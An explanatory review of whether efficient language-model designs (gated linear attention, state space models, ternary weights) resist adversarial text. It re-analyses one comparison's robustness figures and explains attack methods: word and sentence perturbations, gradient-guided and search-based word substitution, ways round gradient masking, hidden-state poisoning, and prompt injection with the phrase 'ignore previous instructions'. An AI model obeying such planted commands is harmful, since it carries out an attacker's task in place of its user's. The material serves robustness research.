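# Can efficient language models also resist adversarial text? Proposed mechanisms and counterarguments

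## What do efficiency and adversarial robustness mean for a language model?

A language model is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It predicts what comes next or, after further training, gives the text a label such as "positive" or "negative". Most well-known language models are transformers, a design whose computing needs rise steeply as the text gets longer. Researchers have spent years proposing more efficient designs, which need less memory, arithmetic or time for roughly the same work. Adversarial robustness is a separate property. A robust model keeps giving the right answer when somebody has deliberately altered the text to make it fail.

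Fan and Tao (2024), in *Towards Resilient and Efficient LLMs*, compared a standard transformer with two more efficient models and found that the efficient ones lost less of their accuracy on adversarial text. The result raised the question of whether one design can deliver both efficiency and robustness, which have no obvious reason to go together. Judging the explanations for it requires some knowledge of how the more efficient models work and how researchers measure robustness.

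### Softmax attention and its price

Softmax attention is the part of a transformer through which one token affects another. Each token arrives as a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and three learned matrices turn this vector into a query, a key and a value. The model takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token so far, including its own. The score comes out large when the two vectors point the same way. The model then exponentiates the scores, divides each by their total so that they add up to one, and uses the results as weights in an average of the values. With the query q_t written as a row, and the keys k_i and values v_i as columns, the output for token t is

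o_t = Σ exp(q_t k_i) v_i^T / Σ exp(q_t k_i), with both sums running from i = 1 to t.

A text of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 of these query-key comparisons, and doubling the length to 2,000 tokens quadruples that to about 2 million. Memory use also grows, because a model writing text has to keep the keys and values of every earlier token. *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes this growing store, the "KV cache", as the starting point for its more efficient design, one of the two that Fan and Tao tested.

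### Attention as a recurrence

The exponential is what forces the model to hold on to every key. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced it with a product φ(q_t) φ(k_i), where φ is a fixed function that the model applies to queries and keys separately. The query then becomes a common factor, and it can move outside the sums:

o_t = φ(q_t) [Σ φ(k_i) v_i^T] / φ(q_t) [Σ φ(k_i)].

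The terms inside the brackets no longer depend on the query, so the model can keep two running totals, add to them at each token and discard the old keys and values. Total computation then grows in proportion to text length, and generating each new token takes the same amount of computation however much text came before it.

Linear attention computes a different function from softmax attention. Katharopoulos and colleagues point out that reproducing the softmax exponential exactly would require a feature map φ with infinitely many dimensions. The two kinds of layer will therefore probably respond differently to an altered word, which could make linear attention either more or less robust.

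Yang and colleagues use a still plainer version, which leaves out φ and the division and which, they note, works well in practice:

S_t = S_(t-1) + k_t v_t^T

o_t = q_t S_t

Expanding the first line from the start of the text gives S_t = Σ k_i v_i^T, so the output is Σ (q_t k_i) v_i^T. This is the same weighted sum of values as before, without the exponential. The matrix S_t is the hidden state, a fixed-size memory that the model updates at every token. Models that work this way are called recurrent.

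For example, suppose such a memory stores a first token with key (1, 0) and value (3, 5), and a second with key (0, 1) and value (2, 7). The state is then a table with rows (3, 5) and (2, 7), and a query of (1, 0) returns the first value, (3, 5). If a third token has key (1, 0) again and value (1, 1), the first row becomes (4, 6). The same query now returns (4, 6), and the original value can't be recovered from that sum. A softmax layer would still have all three keys and values in its cache.

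This loss shows up in practice. Yang and colleagues tested models with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) on extracting facts from documents. On one such task, SWDE, their transformer scored 66.6 and their gated model scored 50.6. But on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension task, the transformer scored 31.5 and the gated model scored 42.6, so a fixed-size memory does not hurt performance on every task.

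### Gates and state space models

Plain linear attention has no way to forget; it can only add. A gate repairs this by multiplying the old state by a factor before the new token goes in:

S_t = G_t * S_(t-1) + k_t v_t^T

Here the star means entry-by-entry multiplication, and every entry of G_t lies between 0 and 1. In the toy case, a gate of 0.5 at the third token would have left a first row of (2.5, 3.5), weighted towards the newest token. Some earlier models used one constant factor for all texts. Gated linear attention (GLA) computes the gate from the current token, so it can preserve the memory at one word and clear part of it at another. Yang and colleagues also bias the gate towards remembering by taking the sixteenth root of its raw value. A raw value of 0.5 becomes about 0.96, so a stored item takes sixteen tokens to fade by half instead of one.

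State space models (SSMs) reached nearly the same equation by a different road, through control theory. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, give a general form:

h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + Δ_t b_t(x_t), with output y_t = c_t(h_t).

The hidden state is h_t, the current input is x_t, A_t sets how much of the old state survives, and Δ_t sets how much of the new token enters. In S4, an early model of this family, A is fixed after training. In Mamba, its best-known successor, A_t depends on the token. A_t corresponds closely to the gate in gated linear attention, b_t to the key and value, and c_t to the query. Yang and colleagues list Mamba, Mamba-2 and several other recurrent models as versions of one equation that differ in how they compute G_t. In Mamba-2, for instance, the gate is a single number per token. Because these factors are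 below one, the influence of old tokens decays. This decay is the basis for the idea that such models might forget an attack through contraction, the property that each update shrinks the difference between two hidden states.

In hybrid models, most layers keep a fixed-size state, while a few softmax attention layers have direct access to the earlier text.

### Ternary weights

Ternary weights change the multiplications inside each layer, whereas gates and recurrences change what happens between tokens. A weight is a parameter that multiplies an input, and a ternary weight can only be −1, 0 or +1. Multiplying the inputs (2, 5, 3) by the weights (+1, 0, −1) and adding the results therefore takes only one subtraction, 2 − 3, because the middle input is skipped. According to *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026), a typical layer with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs ordinarily requires 16 million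 multiplications per token.

Limiting weights to three values also saves memory. Each weight then carries log2(3), or about 1.58, bits of information, as *Efficient Ternary Weight Embedding Model* (2024) notes, while an ordinary weight commonly takes up 16 bits. In theory, two billion weights need about 0.4 gigabytes instead of 4. The saving applies to the finished model. During training, according to *Spectra* (2024), the software keeps a full-precision copy of every weight, rounds it to the nearest of the three values for each pass, and updates that copy as if the rounding had not happened. The rounding would otherwise leave no usable gradient, which a training algorithm or an attacker uses to predict the effect of small changes.

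Ternary weights alone do nothing about text length. BitNet b1.58, the two-billion-parameter model used in the Litespark tests, is in other respects a standard transformer, with softmax attention and its quadratic cost. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling*, tried to push ternary values into the attention step as well, and their 370-million-parameter test model failed to converge in training. So they took attention out and put in a gated recurrence,

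h_t = f_t * h_(t-1) + (1 − f_t) * c_t,

where the model computes both the gate f_t and the new content c_t from the current token. The state here is a vector rather than a matrix, so it is smaller than GLA's. The result, MatMul-Free LM, is the other efficient model in Fan and Tao's comparison. At 2.7 billion parameters it averaged 49.9% on six standard benchmarks, against 50.7% for a transformer trained on the same data. Zhu and colleagues also report 4.19 gigabytes of memory against 48.50 at 13 billion parameters, but above 2.7 billion they filled the networks with random weights, so the larger figures describe running costs and no working model.

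| Design | Memory for weights | Arithmetic | Growth with text length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | full | multiplications throughout | quadratic work, growing cache |
| GLA, Mamba and other SSMs | full | multiplications throughout | linear work, fixed-size state |
| BitNet b1.58 | ternary | mostly additions and subtractions; attention still multiplies | quadratic work, growing cache |
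| MatMul-Free LM | ternary | additions, subtractions and entry-by-entry products | linear work, fixed-size state |

### Three things "simpler" can mean

People call all of these models simpler than a transformer, but they can mean at least three different things. A model can have fewer parameters, which is the only way that DistilBERT, a smaller version of an older transformer, is simpler. It can use operations that require less computation, as BitNet does with its additions. Or it can have a fixed-size memory, as GLA and Mamba do.

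The distinction matters for any argument that simplicity makes a model robust. A GLA layer has about as many parameters as a softmax attention layer, by Yang and colleagues' count, and all the models in Fan and Tao's comparison had 1.3 billion, so small size can't explain why the more efficient ones were more robust. MatMul-Free LM is simpler than a transformer in both of the other senses, so its results can't be used to separate their effects on robustness.

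All of this applies beyond laboratory models. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) tested Jamba-1.7-Mini, a 52-billion-parameter hybrid whose architecture is seven eighths Mamba blocks, and Nemotron-3-Nano, a hybrid built on Mamba-2. The largest Jamba model has 398 billion parameters. The efficiency gains of such models are largest on long documents, which often come from strangers. Le Mercier and colleagues give automated literature review as an example, since some people have already hidden instructions to language models inside scientific papers.

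### What adversarial text looks like

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered so that a model errs, although a person would still give the original answer. The definition includes the person's answer because a model is right to change its answer when the alteration changes the meaning.

Papers in this literature usually take such examples from AdvGLUE, which Wang, Xu and colleagues (*Adversarial GLUE*, 2021) built on GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks. In one of the tasks, SST-2, a model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. AdvGLUE includes attacks on this task at three levels.

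In a word-level attack, the attacker swaps or misspells a few words. For example, one review describes a film's "primitive force", which seems to "bubble up" from the memory of its combatants. Misspelling "bubble" as "bybble" changed the predicted label from positive to negative.

Sentence-level attacks rearrange or pad the whole sentence. One attack turned "I'll bet the video game is a lot more fun than the film" into a contorted paraphrase that opens with "There exists a lot more fun than the film", and the model's label changed from negative to positive. A human reader may well struggle with the paraphrase too. The people Wang and colleagues hired to check this type of paraphrase agreed only weakly with one another. Other sentence-level attacks leave the review unchanged and append a made-up web address as a distraction.

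Human-written examples are new sentences rather than edits of existing ones. For example, "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying" follows a template that tests whether a model tracks the order of opinions. The correct label is positive, but the attacked models predicted negative.

All of these attacks target classification, where the model picks from a short list and one answer is correct. In prompt injection, the attacker instead plants a command, such as "ignore previous instructions" followed by a new task, in text that the model should treat only as material to work on. If the attack succeeds, the model performs the wrong task, perhaps flawlessly. A model unaffected by "bybble" may still follow a planted command, so evidence about one kind of failure applies to the other only with further argument.

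### Static test sets and adaptive attacks

AdvGLUE is a static test set, generated once, so everyone who uses it tests on the same examples. Its automatic attacks targeted three surrogates, BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models, which are all transformers. An example made against one surrogate stayed in the set only if it also fooled the other two. Word-level examples could change at most 15% of the words. Five people then labeled each remaining example, which was kept only if at least four agreed and the majority gave the original label. The filtering removed around 90% of the raw examples.

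Rerunning an attack on each new model is a harder test. TextFooler, one of the methods behind AdvGLUE, ranks the words in a sentence by their importance to the model's answer, then replaces the important ones with near-synonyms. When it is run on a new model, the ranking reflects that model's weaknesses rather than BERT's. An adaptive attack is harder still, because the attacker designs the method around the model and any defences it has. For example, the attacker can search by trial and error if gradients give no useful direction, or look for phrases that overwrite the model's memory if its size is fixed.

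Passing a static test is weaker evidence of robustness than passing a test that searches for examples that break the model. A model that fails on a static set is vulnerable, but one that passes has only been shown to resist those particular examples.

### Two ways of counting the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly, and adversarial accuracy is the same share for adversarial examples. Fan and Tao combine them in the accuracy degradation percentage (ADP):

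ADP = (clean accuracy − adversarial accuracy) / clean accuracy.

They also report the attack success rate (ASR), which they take from AdvGLUE: of the inputs a model first got right, the share it gets wrong after the attack. (Both papers print ASR as a sum of fractions that would divide by zero whenever the model got the original wrong, but their wording leaves no doubt about the meaning.)

Suppose a model labels 180 of 200 reviews correctly, for a clean accuracy of 90%. An attack then makes it mislabel 60 of those 180 but happens to correct 6 of the 20 it had wrong, leaving 126 correct, or 63%. The ADP is (90 − 63) / 90 = 30%, and the ASR is 60 / 180 = 33.3%. ADP is lower because it counts the 6 corrected labels, which ASR ignores. ADP also doesn't require pairs of clean and altered inputs, so one can compute it across two different sets of sentences. ASR does require pairs, so it can't be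 applied to human-written examples, for which Fan and Tao use accuracy instead.

### What one might have expected beforehand

One might expect robustness to require more capacity and computation. A robust classifier has more to learn because it must correctly classify a sentence and every harmless variant of it. Adversarial training, the standard remedy, takes more computation because it generates attacks during training and includes them in the data. On this view, a model with three-valued weights or a limited memory lacks the resources it would need to tell a harmless change from a meaningful one. It would struggle most with sentences like the "perfect, but I used to think" example, where the answer depends on detail that a lossy memory may not preserve.

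The AdvGLUE results only partly support this view. A robust training method called SMART raised RoBERTa's average score on the adversarial tasks from 50.2 to 53.7 but lowered BERT's from 33.7 to 30.3, so extra effort in training did not reliably improve robustness. High scores on ordinary text did not reliably bring robustness either. ELECTRA had the best clean average of the models tested, at 93.2, but fell to 41.7 on the adversarial tasks, while DeBERTa fell from 92.7 to 60.9.

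The opposite expectation is that simpler functions are harder to disturb. A very flexible model can fit details in its training data that mean nothing to a reader, and a small edit that alters such a detail can then change the model's answer. Fan and Tao similarly write that the transformer's complex architecture may make it sensitive to small perturbations. *Efficient Ternary Weight Embedding Model* offers a possible mechanism for ternary models, in which zero weights switch off connections and so discourage overfitting.

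The weak point of this second argument is the word "simple". The argument requires a function whose output changes slowly as the input changes, and none of the usual forms of efficiency guarantees that, whether it is a small parameter count, arithmetic that takes little compute, or a fixed-size memory. For example, multiplying a number by 1,000 is a very simple function, but changing the input by 0.01 changes the output by 10.

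## What did the comparison that raised the question find?

Fan and Tao compared three language models with 1.3 billion parameters each. Transformer++ is the standard transformer, GLA Transformer replaces softmax attention with gated linear attention, and MatMul-Free LM combines ternary weights with a gated recurrence. All three were trained on 100 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a public collection of cleaned and deduplicated text, so neither model size nor the amount of training text can explain differences in their results.

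They then fine-tuned the models, or trained them further on labeled examples, separately for each of four GLUE tasks. One was SST-2, the film-review task. In QQP, the model decides whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In MNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

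Fan and Tao trained every model with the same settings. Each model trained for at most one epoch (a single pass through the training examples), eight examples at a time. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, started at 0.00001. Training ended early if a model stopped improving, and they reported that every model converged before the end of the epoch. They measured clean accuracy on GLUE's development set, which was not used for training, and adversarial accuracy on AdvGLUE.

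Identical settings may still have favored some models over others. Zhu and colleagues, who designed MatMul-Free LM, found that ternary weights need a higher learning rate in pre-training, because a weight often rounds to the same value after a small update. They used a rate of 0.0025 for their model of about this size and 0.0003 for their transformer. The shared fine-tuning rate of 0.00001 may therefore have changed the ternary model less than the other two, which could explain some of its behavior on adversarial text. The fine-tuning did work, since the model reached 92.9% on SST-2, but the comparison didn't include a run at a higher rate.

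### Memory and clean accuracy

Fan and Tao measured efficiency as the average share of an A100 graphics processor's memory in use during fine-tuning. Transformer++ used 57.8%, GLA 47.8% and MatMul-Free LM 43.2%, so GLA used about a sixth less than Transformer++ and MatMul-Free LM about a quarter less. The per-task figures in the same table average slightly higher, at 58.2%, 48.4% and 44.4%. Fan and Tao didn't measure the memory that the finished models need, which is where ternary weights save the most.

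GLA used 30% less memory than Transformer++ on SST-2, which consists of single sentences, but only 8% less on QNLI, the task that took the most memory for all three models. Linear attention should save more as texts get longer, so most of this saving probably didn't come from avoiding quadratic attention. GLUE texts are short, so a fixed-size memory has little to store, and the robustness results may not carry over to the long documents for which people most want such models.

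On clean text, Transformer++ was the most accurate model on all four tasks. Its lead was only 0.3 to 0.5 points on SST-2 and was largest on MNLI, at 2.6 to 3.4 points. The table gives clean accuracy first and adversarial accuracy second, in percent.

| Task | Transformer++ | GLA Transformer | MatMul-Free LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.2 / 61.5 | 92.7 / 65.2 | 92.9 / 62.7 |
| QQP | 84.9 / 80.2 | 83.6 / 81.5 | 83.4 / 79.8 |
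| QNLI | 83.3 / 75.8 | 81.4 / 76.9 | 81.7 / 76.3 |
| MNLI | 78.8 / 71.2 | 76.2 / 72.7 | 75.4 / 72.1 |
| Average, as printed | 85.8 / 72.3 | 83.6 / 74.2 | 83.5 / 72.9 |
| Average, recalculated | 85.05 / 72.18 | 83.48 / 74.08 | 83.35 / 72.73 |

### How much accuracy did each model lose?

On adversarial text, GLA was the most accurate model on every task, beating Transformer++ by 1.1 to 3.7 points. MatMul-Free LM beat Transformer++ on three tasks, by at most 1.2 points, and fell 0.4 points behind on QQP. In the printed averages, GLA led Transformer++ by 1.9 points and MatMul-Free LM led it by 0.6.

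The gaps look larger in the accuracy degradation percentage (ADP), Fan and Tao's main measure of robustness, partly because Transformer++ started with higher clean accuracy. The average ADP is 15.7% for Transformer++, 12.7% for MatMul-Free LM and 11.2% for GLA.

Some of the published numbers are inconsistent with the others. The printed ADP for GLA on SST-2 is 27.5, which is the absolute drop in points (92.7 − 65.2). The formula requires dividing that drop by 92.7, which gives 29.7. GLA's ADP should also be 2.5 instead of 0.4 on QQP, and 4.6 instead of 3.1 on MNLI. All three errors make GLA look more robust than it was. The four GLUE scores of Transformer++ average 85.05, not 85.8. The recalculated figures below come from the published accuracies.

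| ADP (%), printed → recalculated | Transformer++ | GLA Transformer | MatMul-Free LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 34.0 → 34.0 | 27.5 → 29.7 | 32.5 → 32.5 |
| QQP | 5.5 → 5.5 | 0.4 → 2.5 | 4.3 → 4.3 |
| QNLI | 9.0 → 9.0 | 5.6 → 5.5 | 6.6 → 6.6 |
| MNLI | 9.6 → 9.6 | 3.1 → 4.6 | 4.4 → 4.4 |
| Average | 15.7 → 14.5 | 11.2 → 10.6 | 12.7 → 12.0 |

The averages change for a different reason. Fan and Tao seem to have computed them from each model's average accuracies, as in (85.8 − 72.3) / 85.8 = 15.7%, while the recalculated averages are plain means of the four task ADPs. GLA's three wrong entries therefore did not affect its printed average.

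The corrections don't change the ranking of the models. They reduce GLA's advantage over Transformer++ from 4.5 points to 4.0. The claim that GLA had the lowest ADP on every task is wrong, but only because MatMul-Free LM's ADP is 0.2 points lower on MNLI, a negligible difference. The errors are a stronger reason to distrust small gaps. One average is wrong by 0.75 points, which is more than MatMul-Free LM's 0.6-point lead in adversarial accuracy, and sampling error adds further uncertainty.

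### Is the overall level plausible?

All three models lost about a third of their accuracy on SST-2 and less than a tenth on the other tasks. Fan and Tao suggest that sentiment analysis is more fragile because it relies on subtle cues. But the earlier models Wang and colleagues tested when they introduced AdvGLUE don't show this pattern. DeBERTa, the best of these on average, scored 57.9% on both SST-2 and QNLI, 58.4% on the main version of MNLI and 60.4% on QQP.

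The comparison therefore leaves unexplained why the newer models did so well on the other three tasks. The highest accuracies Wang and colleagues report for any model are 64.2% on QQP, 63.8% on QNLI and 58.4% on MNLI. Transformer++ scored 12 to 16 points higher, with 80.2%, 75.8% and 71.2%, although its clean accuracy was no better than that of the older models. On SST-2 it scored 61.5%, below the older models' best of 66.8%.

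One possible cause of the unusually high scores is the choice of examples. AdvGLUE has a small public development set and a larger hidden test set, which requires researchers to submit their models, and Fan and Tao don't say which set they used. Another possible cause is that examples made to fool BERT and RoBERTa transfer poorly to newer models. Efficient design can't explain the high scores, because Transformer++ has them too. The high scores also mean that the attacks lowered all three models' accuracy only slightly on three of the four tasks, so a small number of examples could decide which model lost the least.

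### Results by type of attack

Fan and Tao also split the results by type of attack. A lower attack success rate (ASR) is better, as is higher accuracy on the human-written examples.

| Model | Human-written, accuracy (%) | Word-level, ASR (%) | Sentence-level, ASR (%) | Average ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer++ | 17.1 | 6.5 | 16.3 | 9.3 |
| GLA Transformer | 32.2 | 5.9 | 14.7 | 8.4 |
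| MatMul-Free LM | 17.8 | 5.5 | 16.5 | 9.0 |

Most of these differences are small. Out of every 200 inputs that a model first got right, word-level attacks caused errors on 13 for Transformer++, about 12 for GLA and 11 for MatMul-Free LM. On sentence-level attacks, MatMul-Free LM did very slightly worse than Transformer++. The only evidence by attack type that MatMul-Free LM is more robust is therefore its advantage of one percentage point on word-level attacks.

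The exception is GLA's accuracy on human-written examples, which was almost double that of the other two models. This gap may account for its whole lead in adversarial accuracy. In AdvGLUE's test set, 747 of the 4,674 examples for these four tasks (about 16%) are human-written. If Fan and Tao's examples had a similar mix, a 15.1-point advantage on 16% of them would add about 2.4 points to overall accuracy, more than GLA's average lead of 1.9. This estimate is rough because they don't report the mix, but it suggests that GLA was probably no more accurate than Transformer++ on the automatically altered text.

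The human-written examples mostly test careful reading, so a model could improve on them without becoming any more resistant to tampering. One example, from QNLI, pairs a question about Tony's profession with a sentence saying that Tony and Marilyn were both executives, but that Marilyn is now an assistant. The sentence answers the question, but the models that Wang and colleagues attacked predicted that it did not. Other examples depend on understanding negation or numbers. For another group, people wrote sentences to fool a model, then wrote harder ones after the researchers had retrained it.

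Even GLA's 32.2% is no better than random guessing, which would be right half the time on the tasks with two possible answers and a third of the time on MNLI, which has three. The 17% scores are much worse than guessing, which can happen when a model consistently follows misleading cues in the sentences. A model that followed such cues less consistently would score closer to chance, even if it understood the sentences no better.

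Models with the same kind of attention can also differ this much. On human-written examples that test negation and the order of events, the transformers that Wang and colleagues tested without special robustness training scored between 16.3% (BERT) and 69.0% (T5). Both use softmax attention, and the gap between them is more than three times the gap between GLA and Transformer++. The difference between GLA and Transformer++ could still come from their architectures, but comparing one trained model of each kind can't separate the effect of architecture from that of other differences between the two models.

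### Which transformer did they test?

It is not entirely clear what the baseline was. For the name "Transformer++", Fan and Tao cite a translation model from Thapak and Hore's *Transformer++* (2020). That model has an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. In each attention layer, half of the heads (units that each compute attention separately, in parallel) use ordinary softmax attention. The other half use convolution to combine each word with its neighbors in a fixed window, then relate the result to a summary of the whole sentence. Fan and Tao repeat this description and its formula.

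Thapak and Hore's model had 212 million parameters. It was trained on English-German and English-French sentence pairs, and was also trained to label parts of speech and names. A 1.3-billion-parameter version trained on SlimPajama would have been a new model.

Transformer++ is also the name of a quite different model. Yang and colleagues, who introduced GLA, give this name to their baseline and define it as the architecture of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models. It has no separate encoder and no convolution. Compared with the original transformer, it encodes word positions by rotating the query and key vectors, uses a gated version of the layers between the attention layers, and rescales numbers inside the network in a simpler way. Zhu and colleagues likewise base their Transformer++ on Llama 2. This usage is common in research on efficient models. *Simple linear attention language models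 balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) uses the same definition, and *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) applies the name to a design like those of Llama and Qwen.

Fan and Tao very probably tested the LLaMA-style model. Yang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both trained a Transformer++ with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion SlimPajama tokens, the same size and training data that Fan and Tao report. Pre-training a new model would also have taken a lot of computing. Zhu and colleagues needed about 84 hours on eight H100 processors for models of this size. Fan and Tao describe no pre-training run and say they tested only one size because of limited resources. This evidence is circumstantial, however, and only Fan and Tao or their code could confirm which model they used.

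If it is right, the comparison between GLA and Transformer++ is better than its description suggests. Yang and colleagues trained both on the same subset of text, split into tokens in the same way, and gave both the same kind of gated layers between the attention layers. The main remaining difference is the attention layer, which is what the comparison should isolate. The two were also about equally capable before any fine-tuning, averaging 51.0% and 50.9% on a set of standard benchmarks. MatMul-Free LM started out less capable. Zhu and colleagues report 46.2% for it at this size and 48.0% for their transformer, on a slightly different set of benchmarks.

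If the baseline was the convolutional model, GLA differed from it in several ways at once. The results would then provide little evidence about softmax attention, since half of the baseline's attention heads would have been computing something other than softmax attention.

### The explanations Fan and Tao offer

Fan and Tao offer one explanation for each model. For MatMul-Free LM, they suggest that removing ordinary matrix multiplications from the attention layers "obscures the gradient landscape" that word-level attacks exploit. An attacker with a misleading gradient would be less able to tell which words to alter.

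The evidence for this is a drop of one percentage point in word-level ASR, from 6.5% to 5.5%. GLA, which still uses ordinary matrix multiplications, reached 5.9%, so more than half of the improvement appeared in a model that lacks the supposed cause.

The proposed explanation for GLA is that combining linear attention with gating helps the model filter out noisy input, concentrate on the critical parts of a text and keep hold of the overall context. This would fit a lower ASR on sentence-level attacks that append an irrelevant web address, because a gate could in principle limit the address's effect on the memory. But sentence-level attacks also include paraphrases, which contain no separate noise to remove, and the published results don't distinguish the two. MatMul-Free LM also computes a gate from each token, yet its sentence-level ASR was no better than that of Transformer++. Gating therefore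 can't be sufficient by itself, although GLA's larger memory or its particular form of gate might still make the difference.

The explanation also fits poorly with the examples where GLA gained most. The sentence about Tony and Marilyn has nothing irrelevant to filter out. A model has to keep the two people's jobs apart and identify which job changed. Only a minority of AdvGLUE's human-written examples, those adapted from reading-comprehension questions, work by adding a distracting sentence.

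Fan and Tao link Transformer++'s complex architecture to its sensitivity, and add that the same complexity helps it learn the patterns in ordinary data well. This is at least consistent with its having the best clean accuracy and the highest word-level ASR. However, the uncertainty about which baseline they tested matters most for this explanation. They attribute the model's high memory use to "additional layers and more complex attention mechanisms", which describes the convolutional translation model. If they tested a LLaMA-style transformer, it lacked that complexity, and a version of the argument would have to start from softmax attention instead.

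Fan and Tao write that their explanations come from analyzing the architectures, and that more detailed and reliable insights would require further experiments. They also say the comparison is limited because AdvGLUE covers only known vulnerabilities, they tested a single model size, and a controlled experiment leaves out problems such as noisy or incomplete data. They consider efficient models particularly suitable where both computing resources and robustness matter, and suggest that Transformer++ may still be the better choice where performance is crucial.

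A replication with several fine-tuning runs per model could show whether GLA's advantage on human-written examples persists, and whether the small word-level differences exceed the variation between runs of the same model. It would be even more useful if it published the individual predictions. A search of one preprint archive found no replication, but one may exist elsewhere.

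## Do cheaper operations and low-precision weights hide the gradients an attacker needs?

To explain MatMul-Free LM's slight advantage on word-level attacks, Fan and Tao suggest that attackers use a model's gradient to choose which words to change, and that they can't use the gradient of a model without ordinary matrix multiplications. If both are true, word-level attacks should fail more often against such a model.

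### How a gradient ranks word changes

A language model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The gradient at a token shows how quickly the model's error grows as each number in that vector increases. An attacker wants the error to grow, and can estimate the effect of replacing a word with the dot product

(e_new − e_old) · g

where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the old and new words and g is the gradient at that position.

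Suppose the word "fine" has the embedding (1, 1) and the gradient of the error there is (2, −1). Replacing it with "decent", at (1.2, 0.8), would raise the error by about 0.2 × 2 + (−0.2) × (−1) = 0.6. Replacing it with "nice", at (0.9, 1.3), would lower the error by about 0.5. The attacker therefore tries "decent" first.

One backward pass through the model gives the gradient at every position. The attacker can then use simple arithmetic to estimate the effect of substituting each word in a 32,000-word vocabulary, instead of running the model 32,000 times. The estimate is reliable only for very small changes, and replacing a word is usually a large change, so attackers run the model on a shortlist of the best-scoring words and keep whichever does the most damage. Even an inaccurate estimate is therefore useful if it places some harmful words near the top. According to *Evasion Attacks* (2026),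 the HotFlip method introduced gradient-based changes of this kind for both characters and words.

### Many word attacks use no gradient

TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), needs only the model's outputs. *The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers* (Neshaei, Boreshban and colleagues, 2024) describes how it and two similar attacks, PWWS and PSO, work. The attacker ranks the words by deleting each in turn and recording how much the output changes, which takes 20 extra runs of the model for a 20-word sentence. TextFooler and PWWS then make the best available replacement at each step, while PSO uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for a combination of replacements.

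Attacks such as TextFooler never compute a gradient, so a misleading one can't hinder them. They also don't depend on one architecture. Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to successfully attack BERT, a convolutional network and a recurrent network.

Protection against gradient-guided changes also doesn't reliably extend to other changes. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares HotFlip's gradient-guided replacements with those proposed by a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks. A combination of training methods gave strong protection across most attacks but only slightly reduced failures on the masked model's replacements. Some of those failures may be harmless, since a replacement that fits the context can justify a slightly different score.

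### AdvGLUE never uses the tested model's gradient

Fan and Tao's result doesn't test whether MatMul-Free LM hides its gradients. AdvGLUE is a static test set, so they only ran the model on finished sentences and counted its answers. Any gradients used to make those sentences came from BERT and RoBERTa. Two models that gave the same answers would have the same ASR, even if one had a clear gradient and the other had none.

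The proposed mechanism therefore can't explain the result directly. It could only matter through poor transfer, since a model that works differently from BERT may have different weaknesses, which examples made for BERT may not exploit. The cause would then be a difference in how the models respond to sentences, not the clarity of the gradient.

### Do ternary weights obscure the gradient?

The hypothesis could still be true of attacks that do use the tested model's gradient, but ternary weights alone don't hide that gradient. A ternary layer still computes the product of a matrix and a vector, although the hardware does it by adding and subtracting. With weights (+1, 0, −1) and inputs (2, 5, 3), the output is −1. Raising the first input by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, changing the second has no effect, and raising the third by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.1. The gradient with respect to the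 inputs is therefore the list of weights. The gated recurrence that replaces attention in MatMul-Free LM also consists of operations with ordinary gradients.

The difficulty comes from rounding activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. A small change to an activation usually leaves its rounded value the same. For example, 3.1 and 3.2 both round to 3. The exact gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't show the attacker how to change the input. *Bitnet.cpp* (2025) reports that BitNet b1.58 rounds its activations to 8-bit integers during training. MatMul-Free LM uses the same family of layers, so an attacker would probably face the same problem there.

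However, anyone who trains such a model faces this problem too, because training also follows gradients. The usual solution, which lets training update ternary weights, is to compute gradients as if the rounding step had a slope of one. Researchers call this surrogate gradient the straight-through estimator.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes how an attacker can approximate the gradient when a classifier f receives its input after a step g that has no useful gradient. If g(x) is close to x, as it is when g only rounds, then the gradient of f(g(x)) is approximately the gradient of f, evaluated at g(x). The attacker can average out some of the error by taking many small steps.

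Fan and Tao successfully fine-tuned MatMul-Free LM by gradient descent, which shows that gradients can pass through it. This doesn't prove that the gradient ranks words well for every sentence, because training combines gradients from thousands of examples, which can hide errors in individual ones. Still, the gradients used to train the model to classify film reviews probably contain some useful information about which words affect the classification.

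Non-differentiable arithmetic does not necessarily stop an attacker. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) could not differentiate through a 4-bit model's integer arithmetic, so they obtained gradients by ordinary backpropagation through a copy with identical weight values.

### What gradient masking can and cannot do

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients mislead an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. The examples are only harder to find, so masking protects against attackers who rely on the misleading gradients but stops working when they use better ones or search without gradients.

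Athalye and colleagues demonstrated this on image classifiers. They examined nine defenses from one 2018 conference that were said to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on masking, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two defenses were forms of adversarial training.

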